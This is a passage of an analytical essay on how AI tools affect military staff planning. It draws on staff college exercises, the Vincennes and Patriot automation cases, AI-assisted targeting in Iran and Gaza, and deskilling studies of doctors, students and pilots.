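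Wilcox and Metcalf infer that generative AI can only extend patterns in its training data and cannot reason about a situation without precedent. Taiwan is a poor example, because much has been published about a war over it, so the tool left out something familiar, as the students did. A later result also counts against the general claim. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. This doesn't show that a model would judge a crisis well, because a computer can check a proof but not a policy towards China.

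A staff and an AI tool that start from the same documents may overlook the same problem, and the lack of a warning from the tool then looks like confirmation of the plan. At the bridge, for example, if the division's order never mentions the dam upstream, the officers may not consider what happens when the enemy opens it, and the model's analysis may omit it too.

### When officers reach for the tool

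The Marine Corps' Command and Staff College held five planning exercises in the 2024–25 academic year, and in four of them a few students had access to a language model. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on surveys and the supplier's usage records. Students used the tool most in mission analysis and less in later steps. Many started out keen but grew frustrated when they couldn't get useful answers. Those who kept using it in the later steps reported better answers, either because they had learned to ask better questions or because people who got poor answers had stopped using it.

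Students also preferred to use the tool for subjects they didn't know. An Army artillery officer was much keener to consult it when he served as a supply or information planner in the exercise than when he planned artillery. In the largest exercise, many students worked in their own specialities and often found its answers redundant.

This is sensible in one way, since a novice has more to learn from a general answer than an expert does, but a novice is also less able to catch a mistake. An artillery officer would notice a wrong range for his own guns but might accept a wrong fuel consumption figure for a column of trucks, which a supply officer could check. In the model of flawed plans, the tool is then replacing weaker work, but its users catch fewer of its errors.

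The students often turned to each other and left the tool alone. Much of the refusal in a real headquarters may be like this, with no principle or ban behind it. This is some evidence against the fear that officers will let a machine think for them as soon as they have one. Chapa and Cantu didn't compare the quality of the plans, so it is unknown whether leaving the tool alone made them worse. They recommend requiring teams to consider the tool's output at set points, including when they compare courses of action and assess risk. That would stop officers from ignoring the tool out of habit, but it would also show a machine's answer to every team, including those that would anchor on it.

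### Three orders at Fort Polk

The airborne brigade that dictated its plan to a transcription tool was on a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three of its staff officers write for the Modern War Institute that the brigade produced three complete orders, each in about 23 hours. They say this kept to the one-third rule, so the brigade must have had nearly three days for each operation, while the bridge staff has seven hours. The officers believe they were faster than most brigades, but they give no figures for a staff working without AI.

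The brigade kept AI out of course of action development. The plans officer worked out the concepts at the map with the commander and the operations officer. The executive officer also had a tool generate awkward questions for the staff to answer, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through half an hour early. This division of labour largely fits the arguments from practice and understanding, and it still saved the staff hours of typing.

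The drafts contained wrong unit names, phase lines in the wrong order, invented control measures and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. At the bridge, an error of that size could leave the assault battalion waiting on the bank for its engineers. The section chiefs caught these mistakes, and the officers credit training and discipline, but any errors the staff missed would not have been recorded.

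A simple way to estimate how many errors remain in a draft is to have two officers check it separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second officer found half of the first officer's errors, and so probably found about half of all the errors, which would put the total at about 20. Together they found 16, which suggests that about four remain. The real number will be higher if some errors, such as a missing task, are hard for anyone to see.

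An exercise at the Army's staff college raised a different problem, the length of documents. Sixty-one students played a division staff for two weeks, while an AI system run by a single medical officer played the corps above them. Thad Weist writes in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages, whereas in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. At two minutes a page, that is 40 minutes of reading instead of six. Weist welcomes the extra depth but warns of bulky, shallow products and of officers accepting them uncritically under time pressure, though he did not measure whether officers did so.

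By the third day the system was using its own earlier summaries to project the enemy's movements five days ahead. It also supplied the students' reports about the enemy, so it was partly predicting an enemy it had helped to invent. A good forecast under those conditions is weak evidence that the system could predict a real opponent's movements.

### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people rejecting correct information from a machine. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, instead writes that the ship's combat system, Aegis, mislabelled the airliner as a fighter and that automation bias was a primary cause.

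The official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), supports neither version. Aegis provided accurate data on the plane's position, speed and altitude, along with a transponder code that civilian and military aircraft both use. It did not identify types of aircraft. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement that this remained a matter for human judgement.

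The fighter label came from the crew. An operator picked up a military transponder signal, probably from an aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left, and mistakenly attributed it to the airliner. He announced an F-14, and a colleague typed that label onto the large display, so anyone who then looked at the display saw the wrong label.

The crew made a similar error about altitude. One crew member kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack. The ship's recordings show it climbing the whole time, and it had reached nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired. The officer advising the captain on air threats had the correct altitude on his console but didn't check it. He testified that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The captain, occupied with the gunboats, had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

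So nobody considered the machine's reading and rejected it. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data, which gives some support to people who want staffs to use machines more. But the crew's failure was misplaced trust in colleagues, not algorithm aversion. The investigators suggested that stress had led the man calling out altitudes to distort the data to fit the attack he expected.

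The system's design may have contributed too. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, reports that later studies put more weight on overload and awkward displays. The crew had to compare readings taken at different times to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. An engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator for this in the 1970s.

Aegis may also have caused a mix-up over track numbers, the labels it gave to aircraft. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, writes that the computer gave the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to an American jet that was descending. The captain asked about the old number and heard that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots. The 1988 investigators found no crossover of tracks on the data link, but their finding concerns the airliner's new number. Their timeline shows that an operator called up the old number and got an aircraft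 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, though it had been flying at about 385. These details fit Cox's account, but Ding treats the mix-up only as a possibility.

The clearest case of deference to a machine happened on another ship, the frigate Sides. Its captain correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner but, according to Cox, didn't pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, had a better picture. A planning staff could make the same mistake. A battalion officer who knows the ford is flooded may say nothing, assuming that the brigade, with its AI tool, has already seen the patrol report.

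### Two aircraft in Iraq

Deference to software contributed more to the fatal Patriot accidents of 2003, when the U.S. Army's air-defence missile system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The system had mistaken one for a missile homing in on radar and the other for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

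Individual bias is only part of the explanation. Ding writes that before a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for radar-homing missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or told operators about it in training. The crew had about a minute to decide. Simpson's duty to comply depends on an army knowing that its tool is better than its people, but here the army taught operators to trust a system with a known fault.

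The crews also had weaknesses. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the officers' skill at following the wider air picture. Breaking Defense reports that John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

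It is hard to say how often even a well-documented system like Patriot failed. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put its friendly-fire rate at 18 per cent of engagements, which matches two aircraft in eleven. Ding puts it at 25 per cent, or three in twelve, because he includes an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and its pilot destroyed the battery. Across the 41,000 coalition flights, the two shootdowns come to about one in 20,000. All these figures are correct, but they are based on different incidents or totals. Software can identify almost every aircraft correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires, if friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles.

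The same automation worked well against ballistic missiles, the threat it was built for. Patriot engaged all nine that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such automation, but thought it poorly suited to skies with many friendly aircraft, and recommended more human control. Refusing the automation entirely would have removed the protection against missiles as well as the danger to friendly aircraft. For a planning staff, too, a tool's record in one kind of operation may be a poor guide to its performance in another.

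### Iran, NATO and Gaza

Evidence from current wars is much less complete. According to Shereshevsky, reports suggest that AI decision-support systems played a central role in American and Israeli operations against Iran in 2026. Park and colleagues report that Claude had a role in Maven, the best-known American system of this kind, but they don't say how many suggestions officers checked, changed or rejected in that war, or whether the system improved their decisions.

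In March 2026 an apparent American strike on an Iranian elementary school killed at least 175 people, most of them schoolgirls. When Crootof wrote about it in April, an investigation was under way and nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. She thinks the likely cause was insufficient or inappropriate data in the target-selection system, and she blames the Pentagon's process for choosing targets.

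People have made similar mistakes without AI. Crootof attributes two strikes in Afghanistan to confirmation bias, in which operators read ambiguous information as proof of what they already believed. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians in 2021. She also cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents and traced half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. A commander who refuses AI therefore doesn't return to a safe method. Crootof puts more weight on whether the institution is serious about preventing errors. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and then abolished their posts.

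NATO's version of Maven reached full operational capability in August 2026, and some 550 people have used it in exercises at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). This shows that allied headquarters have adopted the system, but it doesn't show that they plan better with it.

cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* names Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy among the AI-enabled systems Israel has used in Gaza. The sharpest dispute is about how carefully people reviewed what such systems proposed. An anonymous source described spending about 20 seconds on each target and suggested that the human check had become a formality. Shereshevsky, whose experiment found that soldiers were warier of AI than of human analysts, considers that claim unproven.

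Both kinds of evidence can stand, because a source can be right about one unit on certain days whatever the average in an experiment. The length of a check also shows little by itself, because a 20-second check might follow an hour's work by other analysts or might be the only check anyone made. To resolve the dispute, investigators would need logs showing how long reviewers took, what they looked at and how many proposals they rejected, and later findings on which targets were wrong.

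Time for review also depends on how many people an army assigns to it. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes a U.S. Air Force initiative whose goal is to hit 1,000 targets an hour with AI. At that rate, one reviewer would have 3.6 seconds for each target, and a hundred reviewers working without a break would have six minutes.

Accurate systems could increase destruction too. Shereshevsky and his colleague Yuval Shany point out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and that armies have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike every target. AI that finds targets far faster weakens that limit. As one remedy, they consider presuming an AI-assisted strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky concedes that the argument is theoretical, and that armies fighting a bitter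 urban war might cause as much destruction without these systems.

### Why the record is mostly about targets

A mistaken strike leaves wreckage and a list of the dead, and it often leads to an inquiry. Investigators could reconstruct the last minutes of Flight 655 almost second by second because the Vincennes recorded its own data. A poor plan rarely leaves such evidence. If the attack on the bridge fails, the cause might be the draft, an officer's changes to it, the weather or a clever enemy, and nobody can rerun the day with another plan. Successes are even harder to detect, because when a language model finds the clinic in the annexes at 22:00 and the staff moves the artillery target, there is no incident to investigate.

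Evidence from targeting also applies imperfectly to planning. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot battery had minutes or less to answer a narrow question about one aircraft. Their task was closer to the fight at the ford than to the night of planning before it.

During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, the U.S. Air Force scheduled arrivals and departures with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software unit. The military directed 2,627 flights and brought out more than 120,000 people. Ding reports that the tool began to fail as the number of flights outgrew its design, and that the developers fixed it within 12 hours, with users telling them what they needed. It was a scheduling tool, not a language model drafting courses of action, and there was no evacuation planned by hand to compare it with. Still, the planners needed developers to repair their software during a crisis, and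 a brigade cut off from its network could not count on having that help.

Armies could collect much better evidence on planning with little extra work. The brigade at Fort Polk already had a transcript of what its officers said and an AI draft based on it. If staffs also kept the corrected order, with a reason for each change, reviewers could count how many of the tool's errors the officers caught and how many of its sound suggestions they rejected. The records would need to cover routine exercises as well as memorable failures, and include some staffs working without AI.

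## Whether reliance on AI weakens planning skill

One argument for refusing AI is that planners would lose their skill over months or years of relying on it. Most of the trials and exercises described so far lasted minutes, hours or days, which is too short to detect such a loss.

No published study appears to have tested military planners without AI, let them use it for months, and then tested them without it again. Military writers who expect a loss of skill argue from theory or experience. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) applies the argument from practice to what Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's ability to grasp a whole situation quickly. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) draws on staff work at the White House and the Pentagon to warn that too much automation will wither critical thinking,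 but it does not measure the effect. Even a measured decline would be hard to attribute to AI, because American units were already losing the ability to plan in detail before language models existed.

The best evidence comes from doctors, students and pilots.

### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the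 three months after, that share was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without it.

The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Other explanations are harder to rule out. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking.

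*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that the drop is hard to reconcile with lost skill because other measures did not fall significantly. This is a good objection for advanced adenomas, since the average number per patient barely changed. It is weaker for adenomas of all kinds, because their number per patient fell by about a fifth, in line with the main result, although chance could explain that fall.

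Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking study that Zhou cites gives some support for this, because it found that people's eyes travelled less across the image when the software was on. A doctor who keeps that habit when the software is off will still miss adenomas, but a habit is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

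*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a loss of skill lasts. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it and after it was gone. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Detection rate without AI | Before AI | During the months of AI use | After AI was withdrawn |
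|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 22.4% | Not tested |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | Not tested | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | Not tested | 36.3% |

Neither change in Norway was statistically significant, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may have been temporary. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have depended on it. Their results are also compatible with a final rate from about 23 to 31 per cent. The less experienced doctors found more with the software, but about 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

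A brigade that loses its network for one night is like the Polish doctors, because its staff was relying on the tool the day before. If the Norwegian result carries over, a staff that stays offline for months may recover. The Polish figures also give a rough idea of how many more flawed plans a loss of skill could cause. In the model of flawed plans, the practised staff whose tool explained its plans well had about 39 flawed plans in a thousand. If that staff caught a fifth fewer of the tool's flawed drafts, it would have about 50, still far fewer than without the tool. But the Polish doctors had used the software for only three months and still examined the whole bowel themselves, while a tool that drafts a complete plan takes over much more of the work.

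### Students with the answers at hand

Junior officers have less planning skill to lose, but they may never acquire it if they rely on AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group used GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, another used a version that gave hints but held back the answers, and a third had no AI.

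The ordinary chat raised the students' practice grades by 48 per cent, and the hint-giving version raised them by 127 per cent. When everyone then worked without AI, the students who had used the ordinary chat scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had AI. The hint-giving version largely removed this harm but produced no similar gain in unaided work. So a colonel cannot judge how much a captain has learned by the quality of orders the captain writes with an AI tool. The experiment does not show whether the students caught up later.

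Adults can do worse after using AI for a much shorter time. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar with the solutions already loaded. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57 per cent of these, and the others solved 74 per cent. However, Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and the AI could have helped weak participants avoid exclusion. When they screened everyone with a short test beforehand, the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

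The result is better evidence of a change in effort than of lost skill. People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so the AI group had probably had less warm-up, or had come to expect quick answers and stopped trying as hard. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants lost nothing by giving up, whereas a planning staff has strong reasons to persist.

A small experiment by Shen and Tamkin is more worrying for planners because it concerns the ability to check work. As *Brainrot* (2026) summarises it, 52 novice programmers did a task with or without AI. Those with AI were not significantly faster. They understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding errors in it, especially if they had used the AI passively. A junior planner who learns mainly by accepting AI drafts might likewise not learn to find their faults.

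### Pilots who lost their place

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and some of their skills have held up better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation disabled. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, although only two of them ever practised with all the automatic aids off.

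The pilots did much worse when they navigated without the flight computer. Only one got through the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The pilots still knew how to work the older radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. When the experimenters secretly made an altimeter lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

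Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so they cannot prove that the pilots had once been better. They also did not test whether practice would restore the skill. But in an older experiment they describe, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' manual control had held up well, but their ability to remember procedures, keep track of position and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

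Planning depends on skills like these, because an operations officer has to remember where every battalion will be at 15:20, what must happen next and which report doesn't fit. Pilots get more chances to stay in practice than planners do. The pilots in the simulator had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, and airlines expect crews to check the flight computer's work throughout a flight.

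The pilots whose minds wandered most during the simulated flights also made the most navigation errors. Casner and colleagues think that following the automation closely may preserve the skill. Weaker pilots may also find it harder to concentrate.

### Why headquarters might not notice

Doctors and planners both get little feedback on what they missed, but a hospital can compare a doctor's detection rate with last year's, and a headquarters has no comparable measure. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls loss of skill the most visible of the harms it discusses, because people do worse on tests they used to pass. Planners rarely have such tests, and as long as the tool works, their orders still look good even if their own skill has declined.

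Suppose the share of flawed plans that a staff produces without AI doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. Researchers would need about 200 unaided plans from before the change and 200 from after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. A staff that makes ten full plans a year would take twenty years to produce each set. An army could collect each set in a year from twenty such staffs, so it could detect a loss of skill that no single commander would see.

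Frequent changes of post make a loss of planning skill harder to detect. Suppose officers serve two years on a brigade staff, and every school and headquarters adopts AI drafting. After several years, the staff may consist of officers who have always planned with the tool. The headquarters would then be unable to plan without it, even though no individual officer's skill had declined. A study that followed individual officers would miss this, so researchers would also need to give each year's new officers the same planning problem and compare the results.

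Transfers can also slow the loss of planning skill, if an officer arrives from a school or unit that still plans by hand. Officers already spend years away from planning between staff jobs, so some of their skill would fade even without AI. Officers who rely on AI should therefore be compared with today's officers, who already have these gaps in practice.

Not every skill is worth keeping. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer controls the aircraft more safely. Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, wants commanders to decide what their soldiers must be able to do without AI, then train and assess them on it. In the bridge example, few people would mind if officers forgot how to format an annex, but officers still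 need to be able to recognize that a ford is too deep for the plan.

### More practice than exercises allow

Supporters of AI help can reply that it lets officers practise far more. Full exercises are rare and need many people, but a captain with a language model could plan a river crossing on any free evening and test the plan against a simulated enemy. AI umpiring would also speed up each game, as it did at the staff college.

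Suppose a brigade holds two full exercises a year, and its officers add fifty evenings of practice with AI. Even if officers learn only a tenth as much in an evening as in an exercise, they learn as much from the evenings as from five exercises. This depends on the officers doing the planning while the AI plays the enemy or asks questions. If the AI writes the plans, the officers may instead get practice at accepting its drafts.

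AI can help people learn in other fields. In an experiment in which 274 people studied mathematics, those given help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, while those without help improved by less than 2 per cent (*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*). *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class. There is weaker evidence from medicine. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI detection later did better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but the study compared only six doctors and used existing records.

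Learners get reliable feedback on mathematics problems because the answers are known. In a simulated battle, the feedback is only as reliable as the umpire, and AI umpires at the staff college tended to favour the friendly side. An officer who practises with one every week may become confident in weak plans. An AI enemy that makes strange moves does less harm, because the officer still gets practice at replanning. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the models produce wrong information but finds some value in training on unlikely scenarios.

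*Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) describes research sponsored by the U.S. Army into generating such scenarios. No published trial appears to show that officers who practise this way go on to plan better without help. The claim is plausible, and an army could test it cheaply by giving half of a staff course the extra evenings and then having everyone work on the same planning problem without help.

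### Ways to keep the skill

Planning first and consulting AI afterwards keeps the hardest part of the work with the officers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar pattern for doctors, who would form their own hypotheses before looking at the AI's. It presents the benefits as untested. Evidence from students and pilots suggests that people keep or gain more skill when they do the thinking themselves, but it does not show that this order of work is enough. A staff with little time could have each officer spend ten minutes sketching a plan alone before anyone opens the tool. That gives less practice than developing a full course of action, but more than starting from the AI's draft.

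The hint-giving tutor in Turkey is the best evidence for using AI only to criticise, because it avoided most of the harm that ready answers caused. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who said they had used the AI for hints later solved 76 per cent of the problems alone, compared with 65 per cent for those who said they had used it for answers and 77 per cent for those who had never had it. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who had it but ignored it solved 89 per cent. The groups therefore probably differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on an easy test beforehand.

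Officers can also lose the skill of criticizing a plan. If an AI tool always finds the gaps in the fuel plan, they may stop looking for them. The staff could write down the plan's three worst weaknesses before asking the AI for its list, and then compare the two.

Regular exercises without AI have the most support, because they restore the practice that AI has displaced. Mengelkoch's pilots had lost much of their cognitive skill after four months, so one exercise a year may not be enough. Aviation rules require pilots who fly on instruments to have practiced within the past six months, and an army could start with a similar limit for planning and adjust it as results came in.

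The content of the exercises matters too. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the simulator than those who didn't, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures. A staff that plans the same river crossing every spring could have the same problem. The crossing should vary, and sometimes the tool should fail without warning halfway through, when the staff has an AI draft it doesn't fully understand. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) proposes adding compulsory periods of reflection to simulated planning exercises to strengthen independent judgement, which is sensible but untested.

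There is only indirect evidence that requiring officers to write reasons for accepting an AI plan would protect their planning skill. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people used AI more when each request cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. Having to write reasons takes effort, so it might likewise lead officers to rely on AI less. But weaker puzzle-solvers may have asked for more help to begin with, and the experiment attached the cost to asking for help, not to accepting it as this rule would. If officers must justify only acceptance, they may also reject sound plans to avoid the writing, so the rule should cover rejection too. Officers should also have to explain their reasons to the commander aloud, because a language model can write convincing ones in seconds.

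Armies could compare these practices if they measured unaided planning before the tools became routine. In *The Machine Staff*, Richards and Arrington (2026) propose that the Pentagon test smaller staffs with AI at one headquarters. Officers there could do a planning exercise without AI at the start and every six months afterwards, as could officers at a similar headquarters that works as before, so that their results can be compared. The Pentagon may not have much time left to get a baseline, because it added a military version of ChatGPT to its department-wide AI platform in August 2026.
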